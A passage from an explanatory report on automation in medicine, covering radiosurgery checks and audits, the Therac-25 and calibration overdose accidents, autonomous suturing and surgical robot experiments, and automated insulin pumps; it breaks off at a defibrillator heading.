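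Patients seem to do about equally well with a CyberKnife or an ordinary machine. In a French study of 106 people with early lung cancer, the treated tumour was under control after two years in 100% of the CyberKnife group and 97% of the ordinary-machine group, a difference that could be due to chance. The ordinary machine is usually quicker, taking 5 to 10 minutes a session, compared with 10 to 25 for the newest CyberKnifes and up to an hour for older ones.

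No radiosurgery machine could work like the haptic robot, so full delegation fits the necessity hypothesis. Necessity explains why a machine has to do the job, but not why hospitals consider the risk acceptable.

The risk is also greater in radiosurgery than in ordinary radiotherapy, which spreads the dose over many sessions. Suppose a machine delivers 50% too much radiation. If staff notice a skin reaction after the third of 30 sessions and correct the fault, the patient's total dose is 5% too high. If the whole dose is given in one session, it is 50% too high. With so few sessions, staff have little chance to notice an error during the early ones, so they have to find it before treatment starts.

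### The checks before the beam goes on

*AAPM‐RSS Medical Physics Practice Guideline 9.b* (Cirino, Benedict and colleagues, 2025), from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine and the Radiosurgery Society, sets minimum standards for radiosurgery with linear accelerators. Before a clinic treats any patient, physicists measure the beam at every size the clinic will use, enter the measurements into the planning software, and confirm that the software's predictions match further measurements. They then take a phantom through the entire process, from scan to treatment.

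For each patient, the radiation oncologist approves the dose to the target and to the organs, and a medical physicist reviews the plan. Someone must also independently recalculate the dose before treatment. If the team thinks it necessary, they deliver the plan to a phantom and measure the result. For the CyberKnife, the dose usually has to be within 3% of the plan. A stationary phantom can't reproduce breathing motion, so Xu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility of patient‐specific quality assurance (PSQA) for real‐time robotic stereotactic body radiotherapy*, put a detector on a platform that repeats the recorded movement of a patient's tumour.

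The therapists may start the machine only after both the oncologist and the physicist have approved the treatment. The physicist must be in the treatment or control room for the first session, and any member of the team may stop the treatment. These checks cover the machine and the alignment as well as the plan, so they are more thorough than the checks bone-milling teams usually make.

Outside audits give some idea of what the checks miss. In *Comprehensive end‐to‐end dosimetry audit for stereotactic body radiotherapy* (Shaw, Alves and colleagues, 2025), auditors sent a dummy chest to 128 centres in Australia and New Zealand. Each centre scanned it, planned the treatment, ran its own quality checks and delivered the dose as it would to a patient, while the auditors measured the dose. The main test was whether at least 90% of the measured points matched the plan within a combined tolerance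 of 5% in dose and 2 mm in position.

Of 782 plans, 60 failed the audit: 10 of 281 for a simple soft-tissue target, 23 of 238 for the spine and 27 of 263 for the lung. All 60 had passed the centre's own checks, so about 8% of the plans that centres considered ready for a patient failed. The most common problems were a wrong dose inside the target and a misaligned image. A failed audit doesn't mean that a patient would have been harmed, and the auditors' film measurements are uncertain by about 2.5%. The audit also left out breathing, so it probably understates how hard it is to treat the lung.

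Switzerland's results were better, partly because centres could repeat their measurements. Abdollahi, Boucenna and colleagues (2026), in *Dosimetric intercomparison for stereotactic radiotherapy of multiple brain metastases*, compared 30 plans from 24 departments on a model head. Five CyberKnifes delivered doses within about 1% of the plan, and all 30 plans were within 4.3%. But seven centres had repeated their measurements after an unsatisfactory first result, three of them because of an identifiable human error. The one clear outlier came from a machine that nobody had set up for radiosurgery, and the most likely cause was a mistake in moving the couch manually.

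Audits of proton therapy, which uses beams of charged particles instead of X-rays, show how much the site matters. *Trends and Challenges*, a 2026 review, reports these results for 402 phantoms that US auditors analysed between 2009 and 2024:

| Site | Phantoms | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 58 | 97% |
| Head and neck | 65 | 91% |
| Spine | 37 | 89% |
| Prostate | 75 | 76% |
| Lung | 91 | 63% |
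| Liver | 76 | 57% |

The order is close to what we would expect from predictability, with the rigid skull at the top and the organs that breathing moves most at the bottom. The auditors also applied the strictest tolerance to the brain phantoms, so lenient scoring can't explain why they ranked highest. The percentages don't carry over to the CyberKnife because proton dose is more sensitive to small changes in anatomy, since protons stop at a depth that depends on the tissue they cross.

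### A software fault: the Therac-25

The best-documented radiation accidents involved the Therac-25, an ordinary radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The company installed 11 machines, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

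The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one for electron treatment at a metal target, and a filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each type of treatment. Earlier models had separate circuits and mechanical locks that kept the beam off if the equipment was in the wrong position. On the Therac-25, the company left most of this protection to the software.

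In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, but the software checked for corrections only while it was setting the first one. The operator made her correction after that but before the eight seconds were up, so the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one prescribed. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam fired again.

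The patient should have received 180 rads of radiation. Later simulations indicated a dose of between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, about 90 to 140 times as much. He died five months later. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then found the machine's calibration within specification, and staff treated other patients that same day. The company's engineers tested it for a day and couldn't reproduce the fault. An outside firm ruled out an electric shock. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and four days later it gave another patient a fatal overdose. Afterwards, Hager worked through the sequence with the operator and found that the fault appeared when someone edited the prescription quickly.

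None of these checks was careless, but they tested the machine under conditions in which it worked. The dose reading was misleadingly low because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* reports that the Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients before the first accident there. With 95% confidence, 500 patients without an accident would rule out only accident rates above about 0.6%.

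The older Therac-20 offers a nearly controlled comparison. It had the same software error, and at the University of Chicago it blew fuses up to three times a week whenever new students used it. But its separate protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error injured nobody.

The company was slow to accept that software could be the cause. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, and after the second accident it claimed that a new switch arrangement had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, believed this, so they did not blame the machine when a patient developed unexplained burns. In November 1985, a Canadian regulator had asked for an independent lock on the turntable, but the company installed one only after the 1987 recall, when it added hardware safeguards against software errors.

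### A calibration fault: Missouri and Toulouse

The Therac-25's fault appeared only occasionally, but the one at CoxHealth, a hospital group in Springfield, Missouri, was present from the first day. Fierce Healthcare's *CoxHealth announces some BrainLAB stereotactic radiation therapy patients received increased radiation dose* quotes the hospital's explanation that the chief physicist chose the wrong measuring chamber for the smallest beams when the hospital put its radiosurgery system into service in 2004.

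A chamber too big for the beam lies partly outside it and reads too low. The planning software then treats the beam as weaker than it is and keeps it on for longer. If the chamber registers two thirds of the true strength, the patient gets one and a half times the prescribed dose. Wall (2010) reported for the Associated Press that 76 of the 152 patients received 20% to 70% more than the prescribed dose. Those overdoses correspond to readings between 83% and 59% of the true value.

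Staff checked the machine regularly over the next five years, but they used the same chamber, so the checks never revealed the original mistake. In September 2009 a newly hired second physicist questioned the choice of chamber. The hospital suspended the treatment, resumed it for larger tumours in November, and stopped the whole programme in January 2010. It said it had changed its policy to include more safeguards and more trained staff.

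A similar accident had already happened in Toulouse, where the university hospital treated 145 patients with a miscalibrated radiosurgery machine between April 2006 and April 2007. Durand, Redon and colleagues (2010) trace the overdoses to an initial error in estimating scatter factors, the values that describe how a beam's output changes with its size. France's social affairs inspectorate, IGAS, counted 27 other patients treated in the same period through a different attachment that did not cause the overdose. *Report relative to the radiotherapy accident occurred at the C.H.U. of Toulouse* (2007) records that the manufacturer noticed the anomaly in the calibration files and warned the hospital, which stopped using the machine the next day.

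In both cases, someone from outside found the error, through either a fresh look at the instruments or the manufacturer's knowledge of what the calibration files should look like. The German company BrainLAB supplied both the Toulouse machine and the Missouri system, yet the Missouri error continued for more than two years after the Toulouse error was discovered.

### When the check shares the error

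A small calculation illustrates why repeating the Missouri check was useless. Suppose a check catches a fraction $d$ of the errors that it is able to detect, and that a share $s$ of all errors affect the machine and the check alike. After $n$ checks, the fraction of errors still undetected is

$$s + (1-s)(1-d)^n.$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $s = 0.05$, one check misses 14.5% of errors, two together miss about 6%, and ten together miss 5%. Repeating the check cannot bring the figure below $s$. In the delegation rule, shared errors therefore limit how much a hospital can gain from checking more often. Using a different instrument or an outsider's measurement can reduce $s$.

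A second dose calculation may also repeat an error in the first. Some planning methods simplify how radiation scatters where lung meets solid tissue, and two programs with the same simplification would produce the same wrong dose. *Survey results of 3D‐CRT and IMRT quality assurance practice* cites an analysis of audit phantoms in which calculation errors affected 68% of the phantoms that failed and 17% of those that passed.

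Having a person make the check doesn't guarantee independence either. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NMSS-0022. Gamma Stereotactic Radiosurgery* describes a 1998 case in California in which a wrong coordinate setting sent 10 gray, a dose of the size radiosurgery uses to destroy tissue, to the wrong part of a patient's brain. The clinic's procedure for independently verifying coordinates missed the mistake.

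Cirino and colleagues now require physicists to compare their key measurements with those from other machines of the same design, to catch a badly chosen detector. This comparison would very probably have exposed the Missouri error in 2004. It is less useful against a fault in the design, because machines with the same fault could agree with one another. In June 2007 BrainLAB told the French authorities of a generic malfunction in radiosurgery equipment, and Nuclear Events Web-based System's *Deviation of radiation therapy beam used in stereotactic radiosurgery in 4 hospitals* (2007) lists hospitals in Nancy, Montpellier, Tours and Paris.

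### How much the accident records can show

Accident reports are much more useful for learning how things go wrong than how often. The New York Times found that one group of radiosurgery systems had been involved in "scores of errors and overdoses" over five years (*Stereotactic Radiosurgery Overdoses Harm Patients*, 2010). Without the number of treatments, we can't calculate the error rate, which could be one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. For the CyberKnife, there is an estimate of the number of patients treated but no complete count of errors.

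Many errors are also never reported. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study from the late 1980s that found the FDA knew of less than 1% of device-related deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. Only manufacturers and importers had to report them then. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990, but when the Missouri overdoses came to light, a hospital executive said that no federal or state agency required reports of radiation overexposure in Missouri.

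French rules became stricter after the Toulouse accident and an earlier one in Épinal, where misuse of planning software led to overdoses in 24 prostate patients, some of whom died. The country's nuclear safety authority (ASNR, 2026) lists duties to report every incident, write down procedures, and analyse even minor malfunctions. A country that adopts such rules will probably record more accidents at first even if its treatment is getting safer, so raw counts are a poor way to compare safety across countries or years.

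Radiation errors are also hard to detect from patients' symptoms. The Missouri patients showed no alarming symptoms, and the cancer centre's medical director said that radiation damage can look like a tumour. By early 2010, 63% of the 76 overdosed patients had died, compared with 55% (42 people) of the other 76. Many in both groups had a poor prognosis from the start, so these figures can't show whether the extra dose killed anyone. Underdoses are even harder to detect, because a tumour that grows back looks like ordinary treatment failure. Accident reports mostly describe overdoses, whereas auditors find errors in both directions.

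Audits avoid several of these problems because the number of attempts is known and the measurement doesn't depend on symptoms. They have their own bias, since staff know they are being tested and may take extra care. The 8% failure rate in Australia and New Zealand is probably the best available figure for how often errors get past a centre's own checks, but it measures deviations from a plan, not injuries.

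### AI outlines and daily replanning

Developers are now automating the steps that come before the beam. Samadi Miandoab and colleagues list automated outlining among the CyberKnife's planning tools, and the latest version of the CyberKnife uses AI to predict breathing motion. They also describe deep-learning models that predict the dose a plan will deliver. In 14 brain cases, one such model came within about 3% of the target dose in the clinical plans, but as of June 2026 no clinic used these models routinely with the CyberKnife.

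Some of these functions are much easier to check than others. A physicist can test a predicted dose by running a slower, more accurate calculation or by measuring it in a phantom. The regular X-rays test the breathing prediction during treatment. An outline has no comparable test. The plan, the second calculation and the phantom measurement all start from it, so if the software leaves out part of a tumour, every later check will show only that the dose is accurate for the wrong shape. Catching that error depends on a clinician comparing the outline with the scan.

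Daily plan adaptation would depend more on that clinician. Organs change shape between sessions, and accelerators with a built-in MRI scanner let a team see the change and adjust the plan. If the team does this while the patient is lying on the couch, they can't first deliver the new plan to a phantom in the same place, so they would have to rely on a second calculation and their own review. Cirino and colleagues want clinics to leave enough time between the scan and the treatment for staff to reconsider or reschedule, and same-day replanning removes most of that time.

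Under their guideline, the oncologist still approves the dose and the target's position, and the physicist still approves the technical side, however the team produced the plan. In a conventional course, they can do much of this review days ahead. With daily replanning, they would have to do it at each session while the patient waits, and an outline drawn by software is easy to accept without looking closely.

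## Soft-tissue suturing: laboratory and animal experiments

Radiotherapy teams sometimes revise a plan because an organ has changed shape since the day before. A robot stitching bowel would have to revise its plan every few seconds because each stitch shifts the tissue. Researchers first had a robot join the bowels of live pigs in 2016, with a surgeon supervising. Ten years later, there appears to be no published study of a robot autonomously stitching or dissecting soft tissue in a human patient. Machines such as AquaBeam do remove soft tissue in patients, but they follow a map the surgeon has drawn beforehand. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported in September that surgeons still control operations in hospitals.

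### Why a stitch is hard for a machine

To place one stitch, a robot has to pick up a curved needle, push it through both edges of the wound, pull the thread after it and tie a knot. In *SutureBot*, Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI models do this with a research version of the da Vinci keyhole robot. They recorded people performing the steps 1,890 times on a practice pad, then trained models to copy the recordings (imitation learning). In each test, a person marked on the camera picture where the needle should go in and come out.

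The best model picked up the needle in 9 of 10 attempts, pushed it through in 8, pulled it free in 4 and tied the knot in 9. It completed a whole stitch without help in 3 of 10, which is about the 26% expected if each step fails independently. When a person chose the next step instead of the software, the model completed 2 of 10, so the difficulty was in the movements and not in knowing the procedure.

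The needle entered the pad an average of 1.5 mm from the target and came out 2.6 mm from it. Haworth and colleagues think these errors occur partly because the models respond only to the current image and lose track of the needle when tissue hides it. The model completed none of ten stitches on new wound shapes, none in dimmer light from the side and none with different instruments.

Live tissue is harder to operate on autonomously than a practice pad, partly because it moves and bleeds. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a 2021 article on autonomous surgery, lists breathing, gut movements, differences in anatomy and organs that look alike among the difficulties. In *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), the points where the instruments entered the pig's body shifted as the animal breathed and the robot's base drifted. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework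 For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (2026), Gao, Chu and colleagues trained software to recognise the stages of a kidney removal, and it sometimes classified a pause as active surgery when blood or smoke obscured the view.

Surgeons can only partly check a stitch during the operation, because a camera can show where the stitch is but not whether the join will leak. Haworth and colleagues measured position and completion, and say that future tests also need to cover stitch depth, tissue damage and thread tension.

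### STAR: markers, a special tool and an approved plan

The setup of the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) makes suturing easier before the robot starts. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest version. One arm holds a suturing tool and the other holds two cameras. Software uses near-infrared markers on the bowel and the ordinary camera image to find where the stitches should go and how far the tissue has moved. The robot times its movements to the animal's breathing, and a force sensor helps it pull the thread to the right tension. The surgeon reviews the proposed stitch plans, changes one if necessary, and starts it.

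By the definition used here, the markers count as preparation that makes the surroundings more predictable, like the clamp in bone milling. The specialised tool probably also reduces the amount of needle handling STAR has to do, which was difficult for Haworth and colleagues' models.

In the 2016 experiments, Shademan and colleagues had STAR join pig intestines, both in live animals and outside the body. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*, a review, reports that STAR did better than surgeons on a range of tasks, though under carefully controlled conditions. The keyhole version followed in 2022, and its stitches in four live pigs were more even than those of expert surgeons.

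In the later live tests, STAR placed 66% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt. It needed about 0.34 extra attempts per stitch, or roughly one for each stitch that went wrong the first time. In a join of 20 stitches, about seven would need another try. These misses matter less because a robot can usually withdraw a badly placed needle and start again, as surgeons also do. But STAR's success depended on noticing poor placements rather than avoiding them.

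Uniform stitches matter mainly because they should make leaks less likely, and four pigs are far too few to test this. If 5% of surgeons' joins leaked, a robot that was no better would still have an 81% chance of making four sound joins.

STAR meets the definition of a stalled system. It joined bowel in a live animal in 2016, and *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* still described it as preclinical in 2026.

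### SRT-H: learning to recover from mistakes

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci research robot by imitation to do one part of gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset for the same part of the operation, contains more than 18,000 demonstrations from 34 pig gallbladders outside the body. The recordings total about 20 hours and are divided into 17 tasks.

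In this system, a high-level model uses camera images to choose the next instruction in words, such as grabbing the gallbladder, and a low-level model turns the instruction into movements. To teach recovery, people deliberately put the robot into bad situations, such as a missed grasp, and then showed it how to get out of them. When the high-level model recognises such a situation, it replaces the task instruction with a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer.

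The system succeeded in all eight attempts without human intervention, each time on a gallbladder that was not in its training data. ZME Science reports that it corrected itself about six times per procedure, nearly 50 times in total. Without that ability, it would probably have failed most of the eight attempts.

Videos on the project page, *SRT-H* (2025), show the robot missing the gallbladder with its grasper, overshooting with a clip, and aiming one clip at both tubes. It corrected each mistake before doing anything permanent. If it had cut the wrong tube, no later instruction would have undone the cut. The system recovers well because only a few of the movements in this task are irreversible.

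Small failure rates compound over a series of steps, as they do over the stitches around a bowel join. To complete 17 independent steps 95% of the time, a robot has to succeed at each step, after any corrections, 99.7% of the time.

The study compared the robot with one surgeon. Axel Krieger, who led the work, told Science Friday that the robot moved more smoothly but more slowly, partly because the team ran it at a speed that let them step in. The robot also coped with changed starting positions and blood-like dye, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*. Unlike the dye, which changes only the colour of the scene, a bleeding vessel keeps covering the scene until someone stops the flow.

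SRT-H doesn't suture. Haworth and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SRT-H, consider its tasks notably less dexterous than suturing. Gao and colleagues list SRT-H's gallbladder work among experiments on live animals, but all the organs were outside the body.

### Kidney tumours: a new plan before every cut

Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, tested a robot that removes a kidney tumour and leaves the rest of the organ in place. They used hydrogel kidney models made from four patients' scans, and these models don't bleed. In this operation, the surgeon aims to remove the whole tumour inside a thin layer of healthy tissue, called the margin, because cutting into the tumour may leave cancer cells behind.

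One of the robot's two arms carries a depth camera and an electrosurgical needle, which cuts with electric current. The other lifts the tumour with a vacuum cup. The robot first cuts around the tumour and then works beneath it in slices 3 mm apart. Once the cutting goes deep, the surrounding tissue hides the tumour from the camera, so the team trained a neural network to infer the tumour's position from the shape of the visible surface. The training data were thousands of simulated cuts and deformations of each patient's kidney. Before every cut, the robot takes a new picture and plans again. A person has to approve each plan before the needle moves.

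The robot removed the tumour without cutting into it in all eight operations, making 77 cuts in total. The supervisor rejected 20 of the roughly 97 plans the robot proposed, usually because the network's picture of the kidney clearly didn't match the real one. People also fixed the vacuum grip by hand three times. The robot and its supervisor achieved this result together, and nobody knows how many of the rejected plans would have cut the tumour.

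The most useful part of the study is a comparison that kept the kidneys the same and changed only how the robot tracked the tissue. This version of the robot took one picture at the start and assumed that the tumour and its margin would then keep their shape and move with the vacuum cup. It failed all four times. It cut into three tumours, and the supervisor stopped the fourth operation because the needle came too close to the vacuum cup. A single picture and plan are enough for milling clamped bone, which keeps its shape, but they were not enough for soft tissue, even in a model that didn't bleed or breathe.

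A kidney surgeon also operated on one model of each patient's kidney and succeeded all four times. The surgeon took less than four minutes on average, compared with 12 for the robot, and removed less than half as much kidney. But the thinnest part of the surgeon's margin averaged 0.6 mm, compared with 2.2 mm for the robot. The surgeon was free to choose the margin and the robot was aiming for 6 mm, so the comparison doesn't show that either is better.

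### A learned system in live rabbits

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the most advanced live test of a learned system so far. The task was to remove the appendix. The team collected 849 usable demonstrations from four live rabbits by fixing small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments, rather than recording movements on a robot. They then tested the trained model, which controlled two general-purpose robot arms, on four other live rabbits.

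The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. In each, it took 15 to 34 seconds to grasp and lift the appendix, bring in the second instrument and cut with electric current. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot at the handover, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week with no visible abnormality.

The surgeon placed the instruments, told the robot when to move from one phase to the next, and could take back control at any time. The team's software for recognising the phase agreed with the surgeon only 25% of the time during the operations, the same rate as guessing among the four phases. Yee and colleagues therefore don't claim full autonomy. The software also blocked the current unless several conditions held, including that the cutting instrument's jaw was closed. This is a check before commitment, but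 a narrow one, because a closed jaw may still be holding the wrong tissue.

| Experiment | Tissue | What people did during the task | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | Bowel in live pigs | Approved or changed the stitch plan | 66% of stitches right first time in later live tests | Expert surgeons, whose stitches were less even |
| SutureBot | Practice pad | Marked where the needle should go | 3 of 10 stitches | None |
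| SRT-H | Pig gallbladders outside the body | Watched | 8 of 8 | One surgeon, who was faster |
| Kilmer and colleagues | Hydrogel kidneys | Approved every cut, fixed 3 grips | 8 of 8 | One surgeon, 4 of 4 and faster |
| Yee and colleagues | Appendix in live rabbits | Chose each phase | 3 of 4 | None |

A surgeon still made some of the decisions in both live-animal experiments in the table. The only experiment with no human decisions, SRT-H's, used dead tissue. The same year, Long and colleagues tested simulation-trained software on a live animal, where it held tissue back, picked up gauze and placed clips. Yee and colleagues note that these were all assisting tasks and that none involved cutting with electric current.

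### What eight successes can show

Suppose that a robot fails with probability $p$ in each operation and that the operations are independent. The chance of no failures in $n$ operations is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for $p$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With $n = 8$, this gives 0.31, so a perfect record in eight operations is compatible with a robot that fails in almost one operation in three. For the three rabbits in which Yee and colleagues' model took control, the limit is 0.63.

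Counting smaller steps doesn't lower the limit on the failure rate per operation. Kilmer and colleagues' robot made 77 cuts without a failure, which seems to put the failure rate at no more than 3.8% per cut. But an operation takes almost ten cuts, so at that rate 31% of operations would include at least one failure, which is the same limit as before. Kilmer and colleagues also point out that the cuts aren't independent, since an early one changes the shape of the tissue for the later ones.

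Surgeons leave cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue in about 5.5% of partial kidney removals, according to a figure that Kilmer and colleagues cite. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less often than that, a team would need 53 consecutive successes. A robot exactly as good as surgeons would pass this test one time in 20. In practice, researchers would run a larger trial and allow some failures. For a disaster that happens once in 1,000 operations, the team would need about 3,000 consecutive successes.

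The calculation also assumes that the tested cases resemble real ones. Patients may have scars from earlier operations, unusual anatomy or inflamed tissue, and none of these experiments included those conditions, so the uncertainty about patients is larger than 31%.

### Why suturing robots have stalled

Of the possible explanations, unpredictable tissue has the most direct evidence. Kilmer and colleagues' robot went from no successes to eight out of eight when it updated its picture of the tissue. Haworth and colleagues' best model went from three successes in ten to none when the lighting or the instruments changed.

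But unpredictability alone doesn't prevent autonomy. In Gao and colleagues' study, software moved the camera autonomously throughout kidney removals in live pigs and gave surgeons a steadier view than human assistants did. It worked amid the same blood, smoke and moving tissue that a stitching robot would face. Gao and colleagues expect little effect on the camera's work if the software mistakes a pause for active surgery, and a surgeon can move the camera back. Unpredictability seems to matter most when nobody can reverse what the robot does, as the delegation rule predicts.

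The difficulty of checking results explains the delay in automating tumour removal better than the delay in automating suturing. Kilmer and colleagues note that errors in stitching and clipping are visible, whereas a cut into a tumour may go unnoticed until a pathologist examines the tissue hours or days later. They therefore decided against a fully learned system like SRT-H, which has to notice an error before it can correct it. Stitches are easier to check, at least for position. Leaks remain a problem, but human surgeons can't foresee them either.

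The necessity hypothesis fits these experiments well. Surgeons were faster than the robots in both the gallbladder and kidney studies, and the kidney surgeon also succeeded every time. Khanna and colleagues argue that developers should first ask whether an autonomous robot meets a clinical need, or the robot becomes "a solution in search of a problem".

Haworth and colleagues argue that more surgeons are needed. They cite estimates that 67% of the world's population lacks access to surgical care and that the United States will be short of 10,100 to 19,900 surgical specialists by 2036. The shortage would be a strong argument for a robot that could work without a surgeon, but each of these robots has someone watching who can take over. Khanna and colleagues add that the extra sensors and hardware would raise the price of machines that poorer countries already can't afford.

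Cost probably held back STAR more than it will hold back the learned systems, because STAR needs its own arms, cameras and suturing tool. SRT-H and SutureBot run on a research version of a robot that many hospitals already own, the easier route Dupont and colleagues described.

Regulation can't be the main obstacle for the learned systems yet, because their developers are still far from applying for approval. Kilmer and colleagues plan tests in live pigs next, and Yee and colleagues have tested their system on four animals in a single day. Regulation is a more plausible obstacle for STAR, whose developers have had ten years since their first live success, and whose autonomy might mean that it needs the FDA's slower premarket approval. But costs, regulation and the lack of a clear need would all discourage a human trial of STAR, so we can't tell from its absence which mattered most.

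### Will learning solve the problem of unpredictable tissue?

Krieger, who worked on STAR, SRT-H and the kidney robot, is among the most optimistic researchers. He told Healthcare in Europe that SRT-H proves that imitation learning can automate a complex procedure very robustly. The argument is that nobody can write rules for every way tissue might move, but a model can learn to handle the variation from enough examples, including some of things going wrong.

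Khanna and colleagues reply that AI may never be able to replicate surgeons' tacit knowledge, the skill they can't put into words. This is a weak objection to imitation learning, which copies what surgeons do without needing them to explain it. SRT-H learned to clip and cut without anyone writing down how hard to pull or exactly where to hold the tissue.

Their other argument, that even routine operations bring unexpected events, is harder to answer. A model learns from the situations in its recordings, and the most dangerous situations are rare. Haworth and colleagues' models failed after a change as ordinary as dimmer light. More data might fix that. The general-purpose robot models that Haworth and colleagues cite trained on more than a million recordings, over 500 times as many as their own models. Yee and colleagues' sensors could narrow this gap in data, since surgeons still use hand-held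 instruments for about three quarters of keyhole abdominal operations in the United States, and the instruments' movements go unrecorded.

The recordings may have to come from living patients, though. Yee and colleagues found that training on dead rabbits improved the model's predictions only when recordings from live ones were scarce, and did not affect whether it passed their tests. If this also holds for other operations, much of SRT-H's training on dead organs may not carry over to patients.

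Developers also need a way to tell whether a model is getting safer. As Yee and colleagues let more of their network adapt to the surgical recordings, it predicted the surgeon's movements more accurately. But in a simulator, the share of runs in which the instruments strained dangerously against their entry point rose from 6% to 69%. The more dangerous versions therefore did better on the easy test of comparing predictions with recordings. To discover the danger, the team had to build the simulator, which modelled a dead rabbit's organs using standard values for tissue stiffness.

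Some researchers would accept less autonomy. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, an August 2026 review, reports that a growing number of experts think replacing surgeons is the wrong goal. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested a robot that assists by following the thread while a surgeon sews. The surgeon keeps control of the needle, and an assistant's mistakes with the thread are usually easy to correct.

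## Insulin, defibrillation, sedation and diagnosis: product histories outside surgery

The surgical robots and radiation machines described so far work with staff in the room or just outside it. An insulin pump can change its wearer's dose while everyone at home is asleep, and an implanted defibrillator can shock a patient's heart wherever the patient is. Both devices are in routine use, but the census of surgical robots left them out. A sedation machine and a program that screens for eye disease did much worse commercially, even though their mistakes are easier to correct than a defibrillator's.

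### Insulin pumps

In type 1 diabetes the body stops making insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up sugar from the blood. Too little insulin damages the eyes and kidneys over years, and too much can leave a person unconscious within hours.

An automated insulin pump uses a sensor under the skin to estimate glucose every five minutes. Software forecasts the glucose level and adjusts a slow trickle of insulin. Tandem's Control-IQ software forecasts 30 minutes ahead. It can speed up the trickle, slow it, or stop it if the forecast falls below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). If the forecast rises above 180 mg/dL, it can add a correction dose at most once an hour, at only 60% of the dose calculated from the user's settings. The user and a clinician choose those settings beforehand, but nobody approves the individual doses.

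Much of the safety comes from the small doses. Suppose someone needs 24 units of background insulin a day, and one unit lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL. Each five-minute portion is a twelfth of a unit and lowers glucose by about 4 mg/dL, so one bad sensor reading has little effect. If a faulty sensor made the pump deliver double for two hours, the two extra units would lower glucose by 100 mg/dL, which is dangerous for many people. Nobody can remove insulin once it is under the skin, but the wearer can eat sugar and the pump can withhold the next doses. Reversibility is therefore medium, provided a person or device detects the error in time.

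Meals are harder, and most systems still rely on the user to announce them. A plate of pasta might call for six units at once, as much as 72 of those five-minute portions. Sugar from the meal reaches the blood within about half an hour, while injected insulin takes an hour or more to peak and keeps working for several hours. Software that waits for glucose to rise therefore responds late, and if it compensates with a big dose, much of that dose acts after the sugar has gone. The user's announcement lets the software account for the meal before the sensor can detect it. With the iLet pump, users enter only whether the meal is usual-sized, bigger or smaller. In its 13-week randomised trial of 326 people (Russell, Beck and colleagues, 2022, *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*), average HbA1c, a measure of glucose over roughly three months, fell from 7.9% to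 7.3% with the pump and stayed at 7.7% with usual care.

The first pump to adjust background insulin in both directions was Medtronic's 670G, which the FDA approved in 2016. Bergenstal, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *Safety of a Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System in Patients With Type 1 Diabetes*, followed 124 users for three months and recorded no severe episodes of low blood sugar in 12,389 patient-days. That is about 34 patient-years, which rules out only rates above about 9 severe episodes per 100 patient-years. The study had no control group. Control-IQ had a better test because its trial included one. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, assigned 112 people to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and sensor without it. The Control-IQ group's time in the target range rose from 61% to 71%, while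 the other group's stayed at 59%. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. One person in the Control-IQ group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after a pump failure.

The FDA gradually expanded what insulin pump software could do. In 2013 it allowed a pump to stop delivery when glucose was low, in 2016 it allowed one to adjust background insulin, and in 2019 it allowed automatic correction doses. The first permission let the software only withhold insulin, where a mistake does harm slowly. In December 2019 the agency also created a Class II category for dosing software, so later products could avoid the slow premarket approval route. Manufacturers of surgical devices fear that more autonomy will push a device into a higher risk class, but for insulin dosing software the FDA lowered the class after several years of evidence.

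Approval didn't guarantee that people would keep using the automation. Messer, Berget and colleagues (2020), in *Real world hybrid closed-loop discontinuation*, followed 92 young people who started on the 670G, and 30% had stopped using its automatic mode within six months. That system required frequent fingerprick calibrations and often dropped out of automatic mode. Control-IQ users have been much more likely to keep using theirs, and England's health service began rolling out automated systems in 2024. Automated insulin delivery is clearly deployed and has some safety record, including failures outside the dosing software. In 2024 Tandem recalled a phone app that drained its pumps' batteries, and the FDA reported 224 injuries.

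### Defibrillators

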